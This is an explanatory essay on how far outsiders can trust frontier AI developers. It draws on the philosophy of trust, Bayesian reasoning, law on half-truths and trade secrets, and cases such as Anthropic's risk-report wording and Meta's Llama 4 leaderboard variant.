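# Trust in AI developers: honesty, commitment-keeping and the boundary between confidentiality and opacity

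## What it means to trust an AI developer

Trust in AI developers is the practical question of how much outsiders should believe an AI company when it describes its own models as safe or promises to handle them in a certain way. It matters most for frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies make claims about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, how well their safeguards work and what has gone wrong. Customers, investors and legislators act on those claims.

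An AI developer knows far more about its models than outsiders do. Its staff can read the logs of a training run, test versions of the model from before its safety training, and use unreleased models, while a user sees only a chat window. An academic researcher can put thousands of questions to a released model, but usually cannot find out which tests the company ran but did not report. Government testing bodies see some models earlier, largely on terms they have negotiated with the companies. The developer also benefits when people believe it, because a reputation for safety helps it win cautious customers, hire staff and argue against stricter laws. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, a British Academy briefing note, Onora O'Neill and James Bardrick (2017) observed that many failures of trustworthiness have exploited an asymmetry of knowledge, "whether constructed or incidental".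 In AI the asymmetry is partly incidental, because whoever trains a model will know it best, and partly constructed, because the developer decides what to publish.

Outsiders rely mostly on a few kinds of document that developers write about themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A system card is published with a model and describes its tests, abilities and risks. A risk report is a periodic published assessment of the overall risk from a developer's models. An external reviewer is an organisation outside the developer that sees non-public evidence and publishes its own judgement.

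The law now requires some disclosure from AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Even when the law requires a company to publish information, readers still have to decide whether to believe it.

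### Reliance and trust

People rely on plenty of things they do not trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the starting point for much later philosophy of trust, Annette Baier mentioned Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them. For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because someone who trusts leaves another person in a position to do harm and counts on that person's good will not to do it. Her first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

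In another of Baier's examples, somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of a neighbourhood's only food shop. Customers can still rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions, whether or not they trust him, because he wants to protect his profits. Baier added that they may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as that wish does not conflict with his profits. Her qualification fits an AI developer fairly well. Caution is usually profitable, because a model that gives dangerous advice is bad for sales. Outsiders need trust for the times when caution would mean delaying a launch or losing a large contract.

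Baier also treated trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. A hospital can sensibly trust a developer with its billing data but not trust an estimate of how dangerous the developer's next model will be when it comes from the developer itself. B's discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it, because nobody left that decision to her. One could say the same of a company that decides for the public how much risk people should bear.

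According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, past a certain threshold, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less she trusts him. So inspections and audits let outsiders rely on AI companies with less trust, which is, strictly speaking, different from restoring trust and may well be better.

### What trust could rest on

Suppose a week before a launch, staff at an AI developer find a test result suggesting that the new model is much more dangerous than they had thought. Nobody outside the company knows. What reason could an outsider have to expect the company to report it?

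Philosophers have raised two objections to the view that trust depends on good will. People trust strangers without presuming any particular good will, and a person can be reliably benevolent without holding the values that would make her trustworthy on the matter in question. The second problem could easily arise at an AI company, where managers who sincerely want the best for humanity may also believe that releasing the model on schedule serves that goal.

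Russell Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) explains trust through self-interest instead. Hardin argues that I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue and so have reason to take my interests into account. As quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on records, the book says "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". Someone who follows Hardin would ask what the developer stands to lose by hiding the result, and from whom. A corporate customer with a large contract has some grounds for confidence, since the developer wants the renewal. A person who has never used the product but would suffer in a disaster has no relationship with the company to continue. Any interest the company has in looking after her comes from regulators, courts, voters or the press.

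The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes an example from Hardin's critics, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He values the relationship and serves most of their interests, but they don't know why and would not call him trustworthy if they did. The encyclopedia concludes that encapsulated interest seems to describe reliability and falls short of trustworthiness. It also follows that a wish to keep a relationship going protects only those interests whose neglect the other party would notice, and the information gap gives an AI developer considerable control over what outsiders notice.

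Katherine Hawley's account of trust leaves out motives. In her view, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but declining to rely on them to meet it. To be trustworthy in some respect, "it is enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with a person who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to count on the leftovers, but he has no reason to feel betrayed when there are none, because nobody had committed to feeding him.

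In the case of the test result, this approach means looking at the company's record. Did the company commit to publishing such results, in what words, and has it published unwelcome ones before? An outsider can often answer those questions without knowing what executives think, which makes the approach practical for institutions. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) applies it to public officials. On its account, trusting them mainly means judging which commitments they have and whether they are fulfilling them, and only secondarily whether they mean to serve one's interests. Because a promise gives little assurance if breaking it has no consequences, the record counts for more than the wording.

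If distrust requires a commitment, a developer could escape distrust by promising very little. Hawley had a partial answer, which is that commitments may be implicit, unwelcome, or conferred by a role. A company that tells the world it is building a dangerous technology has arguably taken on some duty of candour, whatever its published policies contain. But the more implicit the commitment, the less anyone can predict from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out. The entry also reports a counterexample from Andrew Kirton, in which a ship has sunk, the officers are relatively safe on lifeboats, and the enlisted men are struggling in the water. The rescuers keep to their military duty to save officers first, and an enlisted man who had trusted them to ignore it feels betrayed. A developer could likewise honour its commitments and still let people down, by following a safety framework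 that was too weak to begin with.

O'Neill starts with the more basic question of what anyone should be trying to achieve. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk on the supposed need to restore public trust, she recalled the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and placed their savings with him. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim", she said, and placing it well means judging whether people are competent, honest and reliable in particular respects. In the sense that matters for AI developers, being trustworthy means being honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, whether or not anyone trusts you. All three matter for the unwelcome test result, because the staff must be able to recognise what they have found and the company must describe it honestly every time, including in a bad quarter.

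The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. On O'Neill's view, this figure alone is neither good nor bad news, because it measures an attitude, and whether that attitude is mistaken depends on how the companies behave. A campaign that changed half of those people's minds without changing the companies would be no improvement, and it would do harm if the distrust was deserved.

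O'Neill also doubts the usual remedy. According to the REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work prepared for Britain's national research assessment, she holds that no general mechanism for assessing trust exists, and that excessive regulation to enforce transparency and accountability can undermine the trust it was meant to support. This could plausibly happen with AI. A system card can run to more than a hundred pages, but a reader can infer very little from its length about whether the tests in it were the right ones. Staff who expect hostile lawyers to read every line will write guardedly. However, O'Neill objects to suspicion as a general attitude and asks for particular reasons in particular contexts. There are such reasons with frontier developers, who know far more than outsiders do and have a large commercial interest. Giving outsiders less to read also wouldn't help them judge honesty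 or competence. Her argument therefore supports disclosure that a reader can use to check a claim, which is harder to produce than a long document.

### A company, or the people in it

The discussion so far has assumed that a company can be trusted, which Hawley herself doubted. In *Trustworthy groups and organisations* (2017), she argued that the distinction between trustworthiness and mere reliability does not have the same significance for collectives as for individuals. If she was right, perhaps the public should look for reliability in companies, rather than trustworthiness, and keep its trust for the individuals who run them.

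*Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) sets out Hawley's two reasons and answers them. On a view Bennett takes from Richard Moran, a person who tells you something stands behind her words and invites you to rely on her as well as on the evidence. Hawley's first reason was that nobody freely chooses an organisation's words in that way, because they emerge from internal mechanisms. Her second was about blame. She thought that anger at an organisation is really anger at some of its members or at wider social structures.

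Bennett largely conceded the point about blame. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in which BP's negligence killed 11 workers, people were angry with BP itself. But the negligence may have come from incompetence or cost-cutting, without any disrespect for the people it harmed, so their anger may differ in kind from resentment of a person. Bennett still maintained that companies can speak. Suppose residents worry that a local factory is polluting the water. They can take the company's word, read the evidence it files with the regulator, or test the waste water themselves. Taking its word is a distinct way of learning, with its own danger, because the company can choose misleading words. Denying that companies speak in any real sense would overlook that danger.

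To judge whether an AI model is safe, people can read the developer's assurances in a blog post, study the test results in the system card, or question the model themselves. But they are less able to check the company's claims than people living near a factory, who can test the river for its waste water. Outsiders can't test a model that a developer uses only internally, and a released model's safeguards may hide what it can do without them. People therefore have to rely more on the company's word and on the evidence it chooses to present.

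Bennett proposes that trusting a group means relying on it because of a favourable judgement about its commitments and its capacity to act on them. So a corrupt politician can count on weak courts to keep him out of prison without trusting them. On this account, both people and procedures matter, because a company's capacity to keep a commitment depends on who sees the test results, who can stop a launch, and whether that person's authority would survive a change of chief executive. An honest safety researcher is some reason for confidence in the company, but a weak one if her managers can overrule her in private. The Quinnipiac question was about leaders, but for a promise that has to hold for years, the present leaders' sincerity is probably less informative than the procedures that would bind their successors.

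### How far a statement should move belief

If trust should follow evidence, one can ask how much a developer's statement is worth as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the answer. Expressed in odds, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

In an invented example, an outsider initially thinks a certain kind of safety claim is 80% likely to be true. Companies say "low risk" 95% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Out of 100 such claims, 80 are true and 20 are false, so companies will say "low risk" for 76 of the true ones and 12 of the false ones. Since 76 of those 88 statements are correct, hearing "low risk" should raise the outsider's belief from 80% to about 86%. She learns only a little, because she would quite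 likely have heard the same words even if the claim were false.

Now let an independent check look at the same 100 claims. It passes true claims 95% of the time, just as the companies do, but it passes false ones only 10% of the time. It will pass 76 true claims and 2 false ones, and 76 out of 78 is about 97%. The whole of the improvement comes from the false claims it catches. The difference is larger for an outsider who starts out more doubtful:

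| Belief beforehand | After the company says "low risk" | After the independent check passes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 97% |
| 50% | 61% | 90% |
| 20% | 28% | 70% |

Bad news should change the outsider's belief more than good news does. If she thought a claim was 80% likely and it fails the check, her belief should drop to about 18%. If the company itself does not say "low risk", her belief should drop to 33%, because companies in the example nearly always say so when it is true.

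The 60% may include both companies that know the claim is false and companies that believe it because their tests were too poor to find the problem. The formula treats the two alike, which is enough for a listener who only wants to know whether the model is safe. Anyone trying to improve matters has to distinguish them, because penalties for lying don't fix bad tests. If some combination of better testing and stronger penalties for lying cut the 60% to 30%, the company's claim alone would raise a listener's belief that the model is safe from 80% to about 93%.

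An outsider deciding whether to trust a developer's word has to start with how often such claims have proved true. Nobody knows that rate for frontier developers, partly because a false claim about an unpublished test can stay hidden for years. Moran would object to treating a developer's word as evidence. He argued that a person's word, treated as one more piece of evidence, is poor evidence because the speaker controls it, and that we take someone's word because she has accepted responsibility for its truth. That may be right between people who already have grounds to trust each other, but an outsider is still looking for those grounds.

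The 10% is also a fragile assumption, because it requires the checker to see what the company sees. A reviewer who reads only results the company selected will tend to miss the same problems as the company's own readers. As the reviewer's rate of passing false claims rises towards 60%, their approval becomes no better evidence than the company's word.

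## Lying, misleading and withholding in company statements

A company can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a developer runs five safety tests on a new model, and the model fails one. If the company announces that the model passed all five, it lies. If it truthfully announces only that the model passed its test for help with biological weapons, many readers will assume that it passed the others too. The company could also say that it does not publish test results. Outsiders don't learn about the failed test in any of these cases, but only in the third do they know that the company is withholding information.

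### Lying and misleading

In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul defined a lie, roughly, as saying something you believe is false in a setting where you vouch for its truth. Actors on stage don't vouch for their lines, so they aren't lying. A company that publishes a wrong test result isn't lying either if it believes the result.

On Saul's definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker says, not on what else she conveys. In one example she discussed, a dying woman asks whether her son is well. Her visitor saw him happy and healthy yesterday but has since learned that he is dead. If the visitor replies, "I saw him yesterday and he was fine," she misleads the woman without lying. Many people feel that this is better than lying, but Saul doubted that misleading is any better in itself. In another of her examples, George wants to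 kill Frieda, who has a deadly peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in it, he truthfully says no. It would be odd to give him credit for avoiding a lie.

Courts partly excuse misleading answers that are literally true. A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer testifying in bankruptcy proceedings, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but Bronston had also had a personal account in Geneva. In 1973 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. People who read a system card cannot cross-examine the company, so this reasoning does not excuse misleading statements in it.

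A half-truth is a true statement that misleads by leaving out a fact the listener needs to understand it. "The model passed four safety tests" is a half-truth if it took five. Plain withholding means not disclosing something while saying nothing false or misleading about it. It becomes confidentiality when the company acknowledges that it is withholding information and gives a reason.

### Why misleading comes easily

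*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies "paltering", the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. It opens with President Bill Clinton, who told an interviewer in 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. Their sexual relationship had ended months earlier.

The researchers first asked 100 people to sort nine deceptive acts into paltering, outright lying and silently leaving a false belief uncorrected. Participants got 7.9 right on average, so ordinary people can draw the distinction. The researchers then surveyed 184 managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. Of these, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied outright that often. 32% thought they were being honest when they paltered, compared with 5% when they lied.

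In the next experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer emailed to ask whether it had ever had problems. Everyone could tell the truth, which gave a 30% chance of a sale and a one-dollar bonus. One group could instead lie and say the car had never had problems, which raised the chance to 80%. The other group could instead palter, replying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble last week in the freezing cold, which raised it to 60%. In the second group 71% paltered, while 55% of the first group lied, even though lying gave a better chance of a sale. Participants rated the palter 4.05 and the lie 2.12 on a seven-point scale of how ethical each was.

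In later experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that targets who discovered a palter judged it about as harshly as a lie, while the palterers judged themselves less harshly. Participants also judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question.

One of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university concluded that she had manipulated data in other papers, which she denies. Her four co-authors account for this paper's data on the Many Co-Authors page *Living #49*. Three say she helped collect data only for the survey of managers, and the fourth does not know. The survey percentages therefore warrant more caution than the car experiment, though Todd Rogers has posted the survey data for others to check.

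The finding about self-image probably also applies to a company writing a system card, though that setting is very different from strangers bargaining over a dollar. A communications team can check every sentence for accuracy, feel that it has been honest, and still publish a misleading page because nobody was responsible for checking the overall impression.

### Why silence has more latitude

A company can always comply with a duty not to deceive, if necessary by keeping quiet, but nobody could comply with a duty to disclose everything. A developer that tried would expose its users' private data and its security weaknesses. Deception also leaves customers with less reason to protect themselves than silence does. Customers who know that a company won't discuss its security can ask someone else, assume the worst or buy from a competitor, but they have no reason to do any of those things if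 they falsely believe that the security is excellent.

Silence can do as much harm as lying. If a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous medical advice and tells nobody, patients are no safer than if it had lied to them. The company ought to warn them, but that duty comes from the danger and the company's responsibility for it, and it weakens as the danger shrinks. A developer may have no duty to publish how many chips it used to train a model, but it still should not lie about the number.

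A company that speaks on a subject has to disclose more about it than if it had stayed silent. If a developer cites four passed tests as a reason for confidence, it also has to mention the fifth test, which failed. If a company announces in March that no model has ever broken out of its test environment, and one does in June, leaving the announcement uncorrected misleads anyone who still relies on it. Silence can also mislead if a company has given people reason to draw conclusions from it, for example by promising to announce any failure as soon as it happens.

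A company whose statement creates a false impression has to say only enough to correct it. It can do so by adding facts or by claiming less. For example, it could say, "The model passed the four tests we are able to discuss, and we are not discussing the others." This reveals very little, and no reasonable person would take it to mean that the model passed every test.

### Half-truths in law

American law takes a similar approach. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil, and a United Nations agency had adopted a limit on the sulphur in ships' fuel. Investors led by Moab Partners sued, arguing that Macquarie had concealed how much the limit would hurt the business. Securities regulations required companies to disclose such trends. According to Justia's case summary, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a failure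 to disclose this information could not support a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main federal rule against securities fraud, unless the omission made a statement misleading.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, the U.S. Supreme Court described half-truths as statements that are true only up to a point and leave out "critical qualifying information" (quoted in Baker and Dikkers, 2024). A pure omission occurs when a speaker "says nothing" in circumstances that give the silence no special significance, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake, which is a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents and a half-truth if he tells them he had dessert. The ruling did not give companies a general right to keep quiet because, according to the Court's syllabus, the Securities and Exchange Commission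 can still enforce its own disclosure rules.

For consumers, the main law is the ban on deceptive practices enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product.

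The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive, but it has been wary of treating pure silence as deception. International Harvester had not adequately warned farmers that its tractors could spray hot fuel when someone loosened the fuel cap. In 1984 the FTC ruled that this silence was unfair, a separate offence, but not deceptive.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their safety frameworks. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement can still violate the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

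| Rule | Main audience protected | Honest mistakes | Pure silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC ban on deception | Consumers | Can still break the rule | Usually outside it, but may be unfair |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | Investors | Outside it, unless reckless | Outside it |
| SB 53's ban on false statements | The public | Exempt if reasonable | Outside it, though the act requires some disclosures |

SB 53 fills a gap left by the two federal rules, since a misleading claim about the risk of a disaster may never affect a purchase, and the disaster could harm people who own no shares and buy no AI products. But the California act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only through a short list of causes, such as help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Some other law would have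 to cover misleading claims about lesser dangers.

Walker (2026) reported in Axios on September 30 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest specialist AI developers, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed (*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On October 15, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had issued subpoenas. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026) describes demands for internal records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI. Later in October, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the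 investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that either company deceived anyone. If the FTC brings a deception case, it will have to identify something the companies told consumers, perhaps about safeguards or privacy, that the incident made misleading. Failing to disclose the incident would not be enough on its own. Internal records could let the FTC compare what a company knew with what it published, which outsiders can rarely do.

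### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Outsiders got such a comparison in November 2026, on a narrow but important point. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The number came from the company's own safety framework. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the framework's threshold is met when AI capabilities are progressing, or are about to progress, twice as fast as their best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is plausibly the cause, rather than, for instance, extra computing power. Anthropic called the doubling "a potential early warning", rather than evidence that the threat had already materialised, in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company had listed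 security and monitoring work that it planned to complete by the time its models reached the threshold, so whether the figure was above or below 2 affected what Anthropic should already have done.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the report. The commentator Markus Brinsa compares the public and private wordings in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

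METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence comes closest to a half-truth. It matched the company's best guess, so it was not a lie, and the company had chosen to address the question, which rules out plain withholding. How close it comes to a half-truth depends on how much the missing qualification mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's uncertainty formed a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Moving the centre down to 1.8, to allow for the company's view that its estimate was probably too high,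 would still leave a chance of about 25%. A reader who took "not yet" at face value would have put the chance much lower.

Real readers took it more or less at face value. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), from the financial news service Benzinga, reported that the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. Mowshowitz, who read the report in detail, came away with "just not quite 2x yet". He understood that the figure was close to 2x, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But neither account mentions that the company thought the figure might already be above 2x.

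In Anthropic's favor, it gave METR the version containing the franker sentence. It also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but it evidently left the comparison in. A company trying to hide its doubts would be unlikely to do either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety framework, said that many of METR's findings matched his own view. According to Brinsa, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

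That would have been a better sentence for the August report. On the evidence available, the public wording misled readers about how confident Anthropic was, although it did not misstate the company's best guess. Nothing in METR's account shows an intention to deceive. Secrecy is a weak defence, because competitors could have learned little about how to speed up their own research from the words "and we may already have passed it".

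Anthropic's later statements left more room for doubt. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5, which does not rule out 2. In early November, Cotra reports, Anthropic told prospective investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company files an S-1 before selling shares to the public, and investors can sue if it omits a required material fact, even if no statement in it is misleading. The same week, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided separate evidence on the pace of research, much of it redacted.

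It is doubtful that the August sentence could violate SB 53. Faster research is not on the act's list of catastrophic risks, but a claim about a threshold in a safety framework might count as a claim about following the framework. Anthropic would then rely on the good-faith exception. Its best estimate really was below 2, which supports a claim of good faith, so the dispute would be over whether it was reasonable to leave out the doubt about that estimate.

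METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, and found that Anthropic had summarised a staff survey in a way that counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. METR described a miscount, not a lie. Anyone who compared the survey summary with the responses could have caught the error, whereas the August sentence would have passed the same kind of check.

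### The Llama 4 leaderboard

Meta's half-truth was easier to expose because people could download the model. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into scores like chess ratings. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard.

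The version that scored 1417 was one Meta had tuned for conversation, as the small print of the announcement indicated. Meta had released a different version, which ranked about 32nd once LMArena added it. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the high-scoring model was customised to appeal to human voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat. It separately denied training its models on benchmark test questions.

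A few weeks later *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, added that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard in the run-up to the release. The paper argued that a few large developers could test many variants in private and publish only the best result, which inflated their scores. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta.

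Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the copies will score what they should, but the best score will typically be about 20 points too high. If the company publishes only that score, its model will appear better than it is.

LMArena objected that variants are not identical, and that picking the best one is not a statistical trick if it really is better. It argued that nobody thinks it unfair for the best shooter in professional basketball to have a better record than the average player. It also said that it had announced its private testing policy more than a year earlier, and that new votes keep correcting a model's score after release. These are reasonable answers to the charge that 27 tests must have produced a badly inflated score. They are a weaker defence of Meta's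 announcement, because new votes for a customised model cannot show how well a different model performs.

Meta's case was worse than Anthropic's by the same standard. Both companies published a true statement that left out something material, and both gave careful readers a clue, Meta with the word "experimental". But Anthropic misled readers only about how confident it was in a figure that was close to the threshold anyway. A developer who chose Maverick for its ranking got a model that ranked some 30 places lower. Meta could have prevented this by reporting the released model's score next to the experimental one. Keeping the 27 tests private would have been ordinary withholding if Meta had not advertised a leaderboard score, but once it did, it should also have disclosed how many tests it had run.

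The announcement alone does not show what Meta's staff intended. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. LeCun had not led the Llama 4 team and had left Meta to start his own company, so he was not a direct participant or a disinterested witness. Still, his account makes an innocent mix-up less likely.

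## Trade secrets and what outsiders can infer from silence

AI developers often justify their silence by saying that competitors would profit from the information. U.S. law gives that reason some weight. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court when someone improperly takes, uses or reveals its trade secrets. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information" if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret and it has economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

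To be a trade secret under federal law, information must be valuable partly because other people don't know it. Those people used to be "the public", but according to the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a federal appeals court's guidance on instructing juries, Congress has changed this to anyone else who could profit from revealing or using the secret. In practice, that usually means a competitor. Under the same guidance, an employee's personal skills and talents are not trade secrets, so a researcher who changes jobs can take her expertise with her.

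A developer's training data mix would normally qualify as a trade secret, but the size of a publicly downloadable model would not, because anyone can measure it. A failed safety test is a harder case. If the result would show rivals which training method to avoid, it may well have the kind of value that trade secret law requires. The claim is weaker if the company hides the result only because it would alarm customers, although a lawyer could argue that a competitor would profit by quoting it in sales meetings.

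A genuine trade secret does not exempt its owner from disclosure laws. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act restrains people who would steal a secret and gives immunity to whistleblowers who reveal one in confidence to the authorities. A food company can keep its recipe secret, but must still list the ingredients and name the major allergens.

### The case for trade secrets, and its limits

The usual argument for protecting trade secrets is that companies would otherwise invest less. Suppose a developer pays for fifty failed experiments before it finds a training method that halves its costs. If it had to publish the method, a rival could get the same saving by reading about it, and neither company would be keen to pay for such experiments again. The argument is strongest for knowledge that is expensive to discover but cheap to copy, which describes much of AI research.

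Trade secrecy can also be defended as fair, because a rival that steals a result benefits from work it did not do, even if the developer would have done the research anyway. Trade secret law follows this reasoning fairly closely, since it forbids theft but allows a rival to discover the same method independently. However, AI developers are poorly placed to make this argument, because they built their models partly from other people's writing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a case brought by authors. They had complained that the company downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic pointed out that the judge had found the training itself to be lawful fair use. Still, secrecy about training data can prevent authors from discovering that they have a claim.

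A third argument is that secrecy slows the spread of powerful capabilities to rivals, including foreign governments and companies with weaker safeguards. Congress had a similar worry before it passed the 2016 act. The Congressional Research Service (2014) described considerable interest among members of Congress in reducing trade secret theft and economic espionage. Unlike the other two, this argument is about the interests of people outside the company. But developers tend to think they are more careful than their rivals, and the argument applies only to information that would help a rival build something.

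The philosopher Sissela Bok examined such arguments in *Secrets* (1982). She thought that many secrets, unlike lies, need no justification. She accepted that businesses have reasons to keep some things secret, but argued that those reasons weaken when the hidden facts concern risks to other people. The inventor of a new solvent may have earned a head start over competitors, but that doesn't entitle him to keep his workers from learning that it damages their lungs.

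Bok's objection still allows AI developers many trade secrets. A developer can keep a training method secret and still disclose that the resulting model helped testers plan a cyberattack. The harder cases involve facts that matter both to rivals and to people at risk. From the amount of computing power used to train a model, a competitor can infer something about the developer's strategy, and a safety researcher can estimate roughly how capable the model might be. A rounded figure, or one published six months late, would often be nearly as useful to the researcher and much less useful to the competitor.

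### What developers withhold

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 marked a change in what developers published. Three years earlier, the company had described GPT-3 in some detail, including its 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The GPT-4 report gave test scores and discussed risks at length, but it omitted details of the model's size and architecture and of the hardware, computing power, data and method used to train it. It attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to balance secrecy and scientific openness.

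This was confidentiality, since OpenAI said what kinds of information it was leaving out and why. But it gave two reasons for the whole list, so readers could not tell which reason applied to which item. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more pressing reason.

Developers later began to withhold the raw reasoning text that models write before they answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. The commercial concern is real, because a rival can train its own model on the text. But the text is also some of the best evidence about whether a model is trying to deceive its users, so withholding it is more troubling than withholding the number of parameters.

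The most systematic record of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study led from Stanford University. It scores companies on whether they publish 100 pieces of information about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues gave 13 companies an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95. xAI, which was new to the index, tied with the image company Midjourney for last place at 14. Among the other frontier developers, Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

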